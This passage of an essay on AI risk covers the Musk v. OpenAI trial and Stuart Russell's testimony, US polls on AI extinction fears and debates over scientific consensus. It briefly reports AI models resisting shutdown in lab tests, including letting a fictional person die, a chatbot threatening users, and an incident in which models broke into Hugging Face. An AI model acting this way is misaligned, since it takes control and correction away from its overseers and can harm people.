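The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest models and could give the public "a false sense of security". He also asked Li and other academics to advise the state. Their June 2025 report recommended more transparency, whistleblower protections and outside evaluation. In September 2025 Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The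 report was probably more useful to legislators than either camp's letters, because the academics had to set out evidence and consider objections.

### Why Musk called Russell

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, and later added Microsoft. He claimed they had turned a charity meant to develop AI safely for everyone into a business that enriched insiders. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain purely a nonprofit, and that Musk was trying to hold back a competitor to his own company, xAI.

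Russell was the only expert on AI technology Musk's side called, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026). His job was to explain why it might matter who controls an AI company and what its owners want. If AI were no more dangerous than a word processor, jurors might see little harm in OpenAI putting profit first.

OpenAI asked the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, to exclude Russell under the Daubert standard and the rule against unfairly prejudicial evidence. She considered him qualified and ruled on each of his four opinions, giving her reasons in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 25 March 2026).

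| Russell's opinion | OpenAI's objection | Could the jury hear it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is a powerful, transformative technology | Irrelevant, because he had not assessed OpenAI's own safety practices | Yes |
| AI poses substantial risks without more progress in understanding and controlling it | The same | Yes |
| Companies and governments have strong incentives to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI) despite the risks | It rested on his "say-so" and an anonymous news article | Yes, because he had long experience and cited the huge sums invested |
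| The risks could become catastrophic if nobody deals with them adequately | Speculative and unreliable | No |

### Relevance, prejudice or reliability

The judge rejected OpenAI's argument that the fourth opinion was irrelevant, writing that AI's potential risks were "directly related to Musk's theory of the case".

The problem was that Russell's expert report cited other people's estimates of the chance that AI would cause human extinction. Musk's lawyers confirmed that Russell did not adopt these estimates as his own. Under the hearsay rule, an expert may not simply pass on what others have said outside court, because the other side can't cross-examine those people. The judge added that, to the extent that the opinion relied on unsupported probabilities, the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighed its value as evidence. Her written ruling rested on these two grounds, and she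 did not decide whether a better-supported estimate was possible.

At a hearing on 13 March, OpenAI's lawyer argued that such testimony would be prejudicial because it might make jurors worry about themselves and their families, according to Local News Matters. The lawyer also said that Russell had put the risk at 1% to 3% a year for ten years. That would be about 10% to 26% over the decade (1 − 0.99¹⁰ and 1 − 0.97¹⁰). Musk's lawyers replied that they were not quantifying the risk and had cited industry leaders' estimates only to show that a risk existed.

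The limit became much broader once the trial began. On 30 April Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, planned to show jurors a slide that mentioned catastrophe without a number, and argued that the order had banned only the numbers. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), the judge told him that Russell could not discuss catastrophe or extinction at all. She said the case concerned a charitable trust and that she would not let it get "sidetracked".

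The reason she gave aloud was therefore closer to a lack of relevance, although in March she had found AI's risks relevant in general. Neither ruling was a judgement that the danger is unreal. "There are risks, sure," she told the lawyers, according to NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026). Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reports that she also said a federal court might one day hold a trial about AI's dangers.

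The written ruling seems right, since Russell could not defend figures he didn't accept as his own. The wider ban is more debatable. OpenAI's founders had talked about protecting humanity from dangerous AI, and jurors who can't hear what the danger is will struggle to see why a safety mission mattered. But lawyers could have spent days arguing about extinction without helping anyone decide what Musk had been promised.

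The jury did hear about extinction from Musk, a businessman with a stake in the outcome. When his lawyer asked him for the worst case, he answered "that AI kills everyone", according to KTVU's *Live updates*, and the judge warned him not to say such things again. Jurors could not hear a specialist explain or qualify the claim.

### What Russell told the jury

Russell testified on 4 May. He listed dangers including discrimination, lost jobs, misinformation and chatbots that draw some users into psychosis, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial*. He also spoke about cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. He said the first company to build AGI would gain "a very big advantage" and keep pulling ahead, which gives every company a reason to hurry. In eWeek's account, he described a tension between pursuing AGI and keeping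 it safe.

Russell disclosed a fee of $5,000 an hour, about $250,000 in total, which Wang reports was about a fifth of his yearly earnings. Jurors could reasonably take the fee into account, but Russell had been giving much the same warnings for years without being paid by Musk. OpenAI's witnesses had interests too. Jeremy Kolter, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who sits on OpenAI's board, testified that in his experience the company had not put profit before safety. Josh Achiam, an OpenAI employee who described challenging Musk over safety in 2018, owned a stake worth more than $50 million.

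Before the trial, OpenAI's lawyers used Russell's public positions against him, calling him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. The Midas Project, a campaign group, accused the company of a double standard because Altman had signed the extinction statement himself. The criticism is fair about the name-calling, because "doomer" attacks the belief that extinction is possible. A company can consistently hold that belief and still argue that a particular estimate has no basis.

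In cross-examination the lawyers concentrated on the narrower point that Russell had not evaluated OpenAI's safety policies or examined its corporate documents in detail. This was probably a better tactic than attacking his warnings about extinction, which might have given Musk's side a reason to reintroduce the subject. It also exposed a gap in his evidence, because testimony about OpenAI's own conduct had to come from others, such as the former safety employee and the former board member who testified later that week, as a second report in The Mendocino Voice (2026) describes.

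On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal. Because the verdict was about when he sued, it is not evidence of whether OpenAI neglected safety, let alone of how dangerous AI is.

### What each audience could learn

Legislatures make decisions about the future, so senators can ask directly whether AI might escape control. A witness can answer with any number, even a poorly supported one, and the next senator may change the subject five minutes later. Courts mostly examine what people have already done. Lawyers have months to prepare and can question a witness under oath about fees and sources, and the judge can exclude a number that nobody will defend. But jurors may hear nothing about the event that worries the witness most.

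The most useful exchange about extinction in the case came in a deposition on 2 December 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*. A lawyer asked Russell whether there was a scientifically reliable way to put a percentage on the risk. Russell called it "the right question" and said it was very difficult, partly because nobody understands how these systems work. He said he didn't know where other experts' figures came from. As far as he knew, the economist Daron Acemoglu's 25%, for instance, was just a best guess.

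Russell then made an argument that doesn't depend on those guesses being accurate. He thought people would accept a yearly extinction risk from AI of around one in 100 million, comparable to the risk from asteroids, and saw nothing to suggest that the actual risk was near that low. A risk of 1% a year would be a million times higher, so the argument would still hold if the estimates were a thousand times too high. The argument is clear enough for a sceptic to dispute specific parts of it, replying that nobody can prove a risk to be that small for any powerful new technology, and that the acceptable level is a value judgement.

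He was less careful a moment later, when he said that AI systems consider their own existence more important than that of human beings. Some models have let a fictional person die to avoid being shut down, in tests that researchers designed to provoke this. He described the evidence as qualitative, but he presented the behaviour of some models in artificial situations as a fact about AI systems in general.

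A witness can avoid this by saying what kind of claim each statement is. "Some models have disobeyed shutdown instructions in laboratory tests" is a finding, and the witness should name the tests. "I expect this to get worse as models become more capable" is a forecast, and the witness should give reasons for it and some idea of what would prove it wrong. A witness who quotes someone else's probability should say whether they agree with it and how its author arrived at it. "Governments should therefore license these models" also depends on costs and values, on which the witness has no more authority than any other citizen. Senators could get much of this information by asking every witness the question that the lawyer asked Russell.

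## AI risk in American public opinion and party politics

In September 2026, after the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, Public First polled 2,064 American adults for Politico about the risk that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports that 17% thought this outcome was almost certain, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one. Politico's headline figure of 63% combines all three groups, but only 37% thought the risk was more than moderate.

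Other September polls had similar results. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, and that they want to slow development but not stop it.

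These answers should not be treated as considered forecasts. One adult in six called extinction almost certain, whereas the typical AI researcher in 2023 put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 5%. Few voters act as if they expect extinction, either. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Some people may use such questions to express general unease. Others may feel helpless, like the Minnesota truck driver who brought up the film *Terminator* with the Associated Press and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

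People can also worry that AI threatens human survival without worrying about losing control of it. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

### How far apart the parties are

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but the size of the gap depends on the question. The largest recent survey with party figures is by the AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, which interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers 1,320 adults interviewed in June and July, and its earlier report, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026),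 covers February and March. The table also uses *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, and a May poll by Fox News (2026). Politico's figures compare people who voted for Kamala Harris and for Donald Trump in 2024.

| Opinion | Poll, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative effect on the US over ten years | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 41% | 36% | 5 |
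| Safety is a higher priority than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| There is at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity | Politico, September | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| Developers should pause to reduce the risks | Politico, September | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| The US should coordinate AI rules with other countries | Fox News, May | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% | 22 |
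| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 80% | 58% | 22 |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March | 73% | 8% | 65 |

Republicans and Democrats are at most ten points apart on whether AI is dangerous, and 14 to 22 points apart on how fast it should develop and what the government should do. Only the question that names two politicians produces a gap similar to the 62 points Gallup found on the cause of global warming, and that gap was the smallest among the eight policy areas Annenberg tested. These polls used different samples and wording, so small differences between rows mean little. The question about "the government" is also biased, because in 2026 a Democrat who says the government has done too little is criticising a Republican administration.

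### Agreement on safety rules, disagreement on slowing down

Republicans and Democrats agree on some remedies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults, including most people in both parties, think it is very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Roughly four in ten adults are Republicans or lean that way, so even if everyone who didn't support the standards had been a Republican, about two-thirds of Republicans would still have supported them.

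The disagreement is mainly about whether to slow down when China might not. In AP-NORC polling, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that competing with countries such as China was highly important. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's finding that Americans were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind". People who agree about how dangerous AI is can still disagree about slowing down, because they may expect different things of China or differ in how much they fear a Chinese lead. Better information about AI risk would not resolve those differences.

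Support for caution also depends on the alternative people are offered. In December 2025, Fox News asked voters to choose between careful development to manage the risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten chose careful development. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted a pause because AI was already "good enough", and 31% wanted development to continue because of its benefits. Quinnipiac offered four options: 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. An advocate could accurately quote one of these polls to show overwhelming support for slowing AI, and an opponent could accurately quote another to show a divided country.

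### Views of AI scientists

Americans think less of AI scientists than of climate scientists, but their opinions of AI scientists depend much less on their politics. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) asked national samples of between 1,500 and 1,800 adults to rate each kind of scientist on 13 qualities from 1 to 5, with 5 being the best.

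| Measure | Climate scientists, 2023 | Scientists in general, 2025 | AI scientists, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | 3.83 | 3.91 | 3.65 |
| Trustworthiness | 3.62 | 3.56 | 2.97 |
| Avoiding unintended consequences | 2.99 | 2.85 | 2.33 |
| Gap between liberals and conservatives, all qualities combined | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Variation in ratings that ideology accounts for | 31% | 17% | 2% |

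People rated AI scientists fairly well on competence but doubted their trustworthiness, and above all their ability to avoid unintended consequences. The gap between liberals and conservatives had narrowed from 0.48 points a year earlier. Ideology and choice of news together accounted for 49% of the variation in views of climate scientists but only 7% for AI scientists, which suggests that conservative and liberal news outlets had not yet begun to portray the field in opposite ways.

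The interviews about AI scientists took place in February 2024 and February 2025, so they can't show how the arguments of 2026 affected opinion. The ratings are also hard to interpret because "AI scientists" could mean people who build AI systems, people who warn about them or, like Bengio, people who have done both. Someone might rate AI scientists badly because they seem reckless, which is a reason to worry more about AI risk, or because they seem to exaggerate, which is a reason to worry less. In Annenberg's summary of the study, *AI Perceived More Negatively than Climate Science or Science in General*, Walter says that AI has not been politicised in the United States, "at least not yet".

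The newer polls are about companies instead. Quinnipiac found that 74% of Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025, with Republicans the most trusting. In the Politico poll, about half thought AI leaders who warn of extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Many people therefore distrust these executives in general but think their warnings are sincere, perhaps because they would not expect a company to criticise its own product without a reason.

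### Party cues before 2026

By 2023 politicians were sending partisan signals about AI, as they had about climate change. That October, President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the order, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. State legislators were similarly divided. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) found that Democratic legislators were more likely to support AI bills with strong consumer protections.

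Neither party has been consistent on AI regulation. A Democrat wrote California's AI safety bill, SB 1047, and another Democrat vetoed it. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from Trump's budget bill a measure that would have discouraged states from regulating AI, after many Republican governors objected to it. Trump pursued the same aim by executive order that December.

### The dispute over a slowdown

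The signals became much clearer in September 2026, when Amodei, Altman and Musk all called for slower development of advanced AI. Trump opposed slowing down because he thought China would gain an advantage, and he dismissed warnings about extinction. In November, Amodei proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing. Axios reported that David Sacks, a Trump adviser, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping regulation for its own benefit.

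The charge concerns Amodei's motives, and a self-interested executive can still be right about the danger. It may also act as a party cue, leading Republican voters to see a warning about AI as a company's bid for government favours.

Republican voters showed little sign in September of having followed Trump. In the *Trump and AI* poll, 77% of Republicans approved of how Trump was doing his job as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI, while 18% disapproved and 42% were unsure. Republicans were also uncertain what the policy was, since 42% thought Trump put innovation first and 28% thought he put safety first. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to keep AI risk out of party politics, but the many Republicans who had yet to form an opinion are the people most likely to adopt one from a leader they trust.

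Annenberg's two surveys in 2026 help to show how opinion was moving before this dispute, because 1,241 people took part in both. The share of Republicans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI rose from 53% to 58%, and the share of Democrats from 77% to 80%, but changes this small could easily be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose much more, from 39% to 54% among Republicans and from 57% to 69% among Democrats, even though the Trump administration was promoting them. Republican voters will evidently disagree with the president about something that might raise their electricity bills, but they may find it harder to judge for themselves whether an AI system could escape control.

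Neither party has an advantage on AI. In an AP-NORC poll, 23% said the Democrats would handle AI better, 21% said the Republicans and 39% said neither. An NBC News poll in March, reported by The Washington Times (2026), found that a third of registered voters thought both parties inadequate on AI. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at Annenberg, sees "real potential rewards to either party" in persuading voters that it has the right approach.

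That opportunity also carries the main danger, which is that a prominent Democratic campaign against AI risk could make Republicans less worried about it. Merkley and Stecula think Democratic messages had a similar effect on Republicans' views of climate change. A campaign by Republicans who share the concern, or by both parties together, would be less likely to have that effect.

Campaign donors seeking to influence AI policy have mostly avoided choosing a party. In 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to support candidates who oppose strict AI laws. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports candidates who want safeguards. Both groups back Democrats and Republicans. This spending may delay AI becoming a partisan issue,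 but it also lets each side accuse the other of being bought by an AI company.

The midterm elections of November 2026 are a poor guide to opinion on AI risk. Few voters ranked AI among their main concerns, and Ortutay and Sanders describe data centres as the AI issue that was prominent in major races. A voter can oppose a data centre because of its noise or water use without having a view on whether AI could cause human extinction.

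### Experiments on warnings about AI

Researchers have also tested how people respond to particular messages about AI risk. The three best-known recent tests measured reactions, such as concern or willingness to act, but not whether people understood the risk better afterwards.

The most rigorous of them tested the common objection that talking about extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. In work published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines about catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more than catastrophe did throughout.

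This is good evidence that a person can worry about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) rightly notes that this evidence doesn't settle whether talk of extinction diverts research funding or regulators' attention, since these depend on institutions and not on how readers feel after seeing a headline. The experiments also can't show whether readers became better informed, because an exaggerated headline might have raised concern as much as an accurate one.

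Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, wanted to know which messages would move people to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to engage the public on AI risk. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. The sets were drawn from 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

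The paper's conclusion that existential risk is "not an effective theme for engaging the public" goes further than its results. In a forced ranking, some theme has to come last, even if every message makes people more willing to act. The study had no comparison group that saw no message, and participants didn't have to sign or send anything. Each theme was represented by only three messages, so a single unpopular sentence about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health. The test also took place nine months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so a message about loss of control could not use that example.

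A bigger concern is that Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to talk about jobs and children to build support for policies that reduce AI risks generally. They acknowledge that news of a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot can make people think such deaths are more common than they are, yet they treat these stories as useful for making AI a political issue. This may persuade people, but it would leave them with a false idea of one risk and no better idea of the others. It might also fail to produce the right policies, because a law that protects teenagers from chatbots would not stop an AI system from escaping a laboratory.

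In July and August 2026 the research firm Engagious ran two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women, who reacted to a script by turning a dial. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found the warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei in the first script fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The second script replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and catastrophic risks now seemed plausible to people in both camps.

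These focus groups can't prove that a real event convinced people who distrust the executives, though it is plausible that it did. Engagious did not assign participants at random to the two scripts, so differences between the people in each group may explain the different responses. It also changed other things between rounds. The second script admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some sceptics more receptive. The script arguing for rapid AI progress contained what Engagious called "weak arguments", so the groups did not show how persuasive the warnings would be against a good reply.

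Telling people about the break-in gives them true information. But Engagious reports that participants came to see future dangers as reality instead of conjecture, and one contained incident can't justify that. It shows that AI systems can cause harm nobody asked for, but it doesn't show that they are likely to cause a catastrophe. A script meant to inform people would include how the attack ended and the disagreement among experts about what it implies.

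Campaigners may not need the more frightening version. In the first round, participants supported all six proposed safety measures, including a shutdown switch and compulsory incident reports, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives disliked the general idea of "more regulation" but accepted specific rules.

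## Arguments over seeking a public consensus on AI risk

Some researchers want scientists to work out a common position on AI risk that governments can cite, even though safety rules can win support from people who disagree about the danger. Others think that waiting for consensus would be dangerous, or that nobody yet knows enough about AI catastrophes for agreement to mean much.

### A conference in the role of the IPCC

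In *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, Stanford researcher Bommasani (2025) proposes that NeurIPS, the field's leading research conference, should establish what experts agree on. More than 16,000 people attended the conference in person in 2024. Bommasani distinguishes this task from producing evidence, which universities and companies do, and summarising it, which Bengio's International AI Safety Report does. Bommasani saw nobody establishing what experts agree on. The UN panel now does part of this work, but it doesn't disclose how far its members agree on each finding.

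He suggests three trials. A standing working group would meet through the year and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track would invite surveys of researchers' opinions and analyses of conflicting evidence. In the third trial, the conference would hold debates on open questions, with surveys of researchers before and after the conference. He would also adopt the IPCC's open nominations, its use of discussion instead of voting, and its fixed terms for expressing uncertainty.

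His sample questions are narrow. One is which safety tests measure what they are supposed to measure, and at what cost. Another is how a law should identify the riskiest models. President Biden's order relied on the amount of computing used in training, but researchers dispute whether that is a good guide to risk.

Some critics think AI researchers are too divided to reach a consensus. Bommasani replies that climate scientists once disagreed vehemently too. This is his weakest answer, because climate scientists had decades of measurements to help them agree, and AI researchers may not get the same. His better answer is that researchers who disagree can still agree on shared needs, such as better measurement, and on how to reduce their uncertainty.

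He also concedes a problem with his model. Critics of the IPCC say that seeking consensus favours central estimates and plays down extreme outcomes, which AI experts disagree about most. A conference could therefore publish an accurate statement about safety tests and leave the public thinking that researchers don't take catastrophe seriously. It could avoid this by publishing the full range of answers to its surveys.

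The conference's ties to industry are harder to deal with. Bommasani acknowledges that AI companies supply much of its funding and many of its attendees. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, report that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at the 2023 meeting. Bommasani would manage these conflicts much as the conference does in peer review. But a reviewer with a conflict can pass the paper to someone else, while a large part of the field could share a conflict over a law on AI because it could affect their employers or funders. Reporting the answers of company staff and academics separately would help, though many academics have taken company money too.

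### When asking for evidence delays action

Casper and his co-authors think evidence is essential, but oppose demanding a lot of it before passing any rule. Companies control much of the evidence. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users, and the company never published a report explaining why. Some disasters also give little warning. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986.

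They then compare today's debate with the tobacco industry's tactics. They print three unattributed quotations that call for more evidence before acting, and invite readers to guess the speakers. The quotations come from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, an opponent of climate action in 1990 and members of Congress criticising SB 1047 in 2024.

The resemblance between calls for more proof about smoking and about AI risk proves little, because whether such a call is fair or evasive depends on what researchers already know. By 1965 the Surgeon General's committee had already reported on smoking, so a call for more proof was hard to justify. Nobody has comparable evidence about AI catastrophes.

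Casper and colleagues make a better argument by distinguishing substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it, mostly by requiring them to keep and disclose records. Although ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, it is a reason to introduce reporting requirements sooner. They list 15 process rules, including registration of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they credited the European Union with nine of the 15 and the United States with one.

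They are too quick to dismiss the burden of accidentally registering too many companies. Calling it "practically negligible" beside the list of risks that AI poses to society assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Process rules also mainly produce evidence about systems that already exist, and can't show how a much more capable one would behave.

The paper also shows that an earlier article calling for evidence-based AI policy, by Bommasani and 16 other academics, did not disclose that five of the 17 had business ties. One was a vice president at Meta, and others had co-founded AI companies. A later note said that "several authors" had unlisted affiliations, but did not name them. Legislators might have read the article differently had they known about these ties, though the ties don't make it wrong.

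### Whether the probabilities are worth anything

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) presents the sceptics' case against acting on estimates of extinction risk. It describes three ways to justify a probability. Insurers use past cases. Astronomers use a theory to extrapolate from thousands of small asteroid impacts to the rare large ones. Other forecasters ask people to trust their track record. AI has never caused an extinction and no theory predicts how often it would, so estimates of that risk can rest only on the forecasters' track record.

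Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record can't show whether their estimates of very unlikely events are reliable. They compare a forecaster who always gives the true probability with one who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet they calculate that, if the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would get the better score, even with a scoring rule that heavily penalises confident mistakes.

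That number is so large partly because Narayanan and Kapoor give the two forecasters different questions, so luck affects the scores far more than the difference in skill does. If both forecasters answered the same questions, luck would affect them almost equally and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough. If every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%, about 1,000 would do. The test would be laborious but possible, so they go too far in calling such errors undetectable. They have better grounds for doubting that skill at forecasting other rare events would carry over to human extinction.

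*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus, replies that numbers make forecasters accountable. Some evidence supports this. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave only a 9.7% probability to AI test results that have since occurred, according to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. This is a reason to trust them less on the speed of AI progress, though it doesn't show that their extinction estimates were too low.

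Narayanan and Kapoor also want policymakers to ignore surveys that average researchers' guesses. This is good advice for judging how large the risk is, but a consensus message is about what researchers believe, and a well-designed survey is the best way to find that out.

Their position has a gap too, because they also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader asked how they could know this if the risk is so uncertain. In a footnote they put the burden of proof on those who want to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable political principle but not evidence about AI. For now they favour policies that would do good whether the risk is large or negligible. Most of the 15 process rules seem to qualify, so the two sides agree more on what governments should do first than on how worried to be.

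### The price of scientific caution

Ajeya Cotra thinks the danger is serious but has some sympathy for Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Science and speculation* (2026), she compares science to a court, where judges exclude rumours even though some are true. Scientists similarly give little weight to arguments that nobody can yet test. She values this caution. If governments stopped requiring scientific support for their policies, she would expect vaccine bans sooner than sensible AI laws.

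Seeking a consensus causes delay. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and Cotra thinks scientists took about 80 more years to reach a consensus. The example was chosen with hindsight, since most bold predictions from the 1890s have been forgotten, and Arrhenius expected the warming to be pleasant. But if AI could become uncontrollable within a few years, even a much shorter delay would be too long, and Cotra thinks scientific caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed."

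She gives an example from METR, which evaluates AI models. In a randomised trial, METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. When researchers tried to study the tools of late 2025, some programmers dropped out or switched tasks because they did not want to risk having to work without AI.

Cotra still hopes that scientists can agree in time on enough to support serious technical standards, because each new model gives them more to study. But rapid progress also makes each study out of date sooner, as the METR trial shows. Researchers would do better to seek agreement on patterns that persist across models, such as breaking instructions in tests, than on what the latest model can do.

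### Honest doubt and manufactured doubt

In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, considered whether companies might copy the cigarette makers and spread doubt about superintelligence to avoid regulation. He thought such a campaign could be unusually effective because many of the people who know most about AI also build it, whereas tobacco growers did not study lung cancer, and because superintelligence can't be tested decisively when it doesn't exist. At the time he found only hints of one.

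GCRI's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* summarises Baum's second paper of that year, on what to do about false claims. Some of his proposals are harmless, such as teaching prominent AI researchers about superintelligence, building expert agreement and explaining clearly why a claim is false. Others would put pressure on speakers, through reputational penalties for people who spread misinformation, less media attention to debates over whether it might be correct, and legal requirements like those imposed on the tobacco industry in *United States v. Philip Morris*.

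These stronger measures require someone to decide what is false, and Baum acknowledged that experts had no consensus on superintelligence, which is still the case. LeCun's optimism could count as misinformation under such rules, and so could Yampolskiy's pessimism, since Baum also worried about false claims that would stop people from building a beneficial system. The Lancet statement on the coronavirus showed how easily scientists can condemn a reasonable question along with wild rumours.

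The Philip Morris case offers a better test than the one Baum's wording suggests. In 2006 the judge, relying heavily on the companies' internal documents, ruled against them because they had knowingly deceived the public, not because they were sceptical. The equivalent in AI would be a company that hides its own alarming test results, or a lobby group whose staff privately reject the argument they are paid to make. A financial interest is a reason to look for evidence of such deception, but it isn't enough to show it.

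The tobacco comparison is also a poor fit for the leading AI companies. No cigarette company asked the government to slow cigarette sales, but the heads of several AI companies have called for slower development. Baum had allowed for something like this, noting that companies might express concern to look responsible and so avoid regulation.

### Staying out of party politics

Heninger drew advice for AI safety campaigners from his history of American environmentalism. His main recommendation is to make allies in both parties, including congressional staff and think tank analysts, and to keep trying after a split begins. As late as 1995, he notes, only one conservative think tank regularly promoted climate scepticism. He also advises campaigners to:

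- avoid fighting for badly drafted laws and losing;
- take no position on unrelated issues;
- work on local questions, where party loyalty matters less;
- keep claims about facts separate from policy demands.

He admits that learning too much from one movement is risky. The last item is worth following even if it persuades nobody, because it helps people understand which claims rest on evidence. The advice about local questions suits AI badly because the obvious local issue, data centres, has little to do with losing control of AI.

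*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a forum essay, warns against speaking out on unrelated issues. It imagines an astronomer who says an asteroid has a 50% chance of hitting Earth, then keeps posting about zoning reform. People would start to doubt the warning. The essay asks safety organisations to endorse no candidates, except perhaps over AI safety, and asks prominent figures not to promote their other causes publicly. Zhang's experiment on Nature's endorsement of Biden lends some support to the advice against endorsements. The essay offers no evidence that researchers' posts about housing have changed anyone's mind about AI.

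It also explains why careful presentation may not be enough. Climate campaigners appealed to people's concern for their children, but the issue still became partisan because carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened particular industries. Strict AI laws would likewise cost some of the world's richest companies money, giving them a reason to fight however neutral the message. Restraint by campaigners can deny these companies easy arguments but can't remove their motive, so the essay advises campaigners to keep recruiting supporters in both parties.

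Other writers think a narrow movement is too weak to win. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that technical specialists sounded the alarm before building a coalition with broad appeal, and that hedged demands about superintelligence attract few people. In *Notes from the other existential risk*, a climate campaigner recalls that messages such as "97% of scientists agree" did little to connect climate change with daily life, and suggests focusing more on everyday concerns such as jobs and children.

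This may be sound advice for a protest movement, but a scientific body has done its job if its consensus message corrects people's estimates of scientific agreement, even if nobody joins a protest as a result.

### Publishing the disagreement

Scientists can also publish a useful account of their disagreement instead of trying to end it. One method is the adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes one that ran in April and May 2023 with 22 participants. The two sides hardly converged. The concerned group, made up of AI risk specialists, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group, made up mainly of superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

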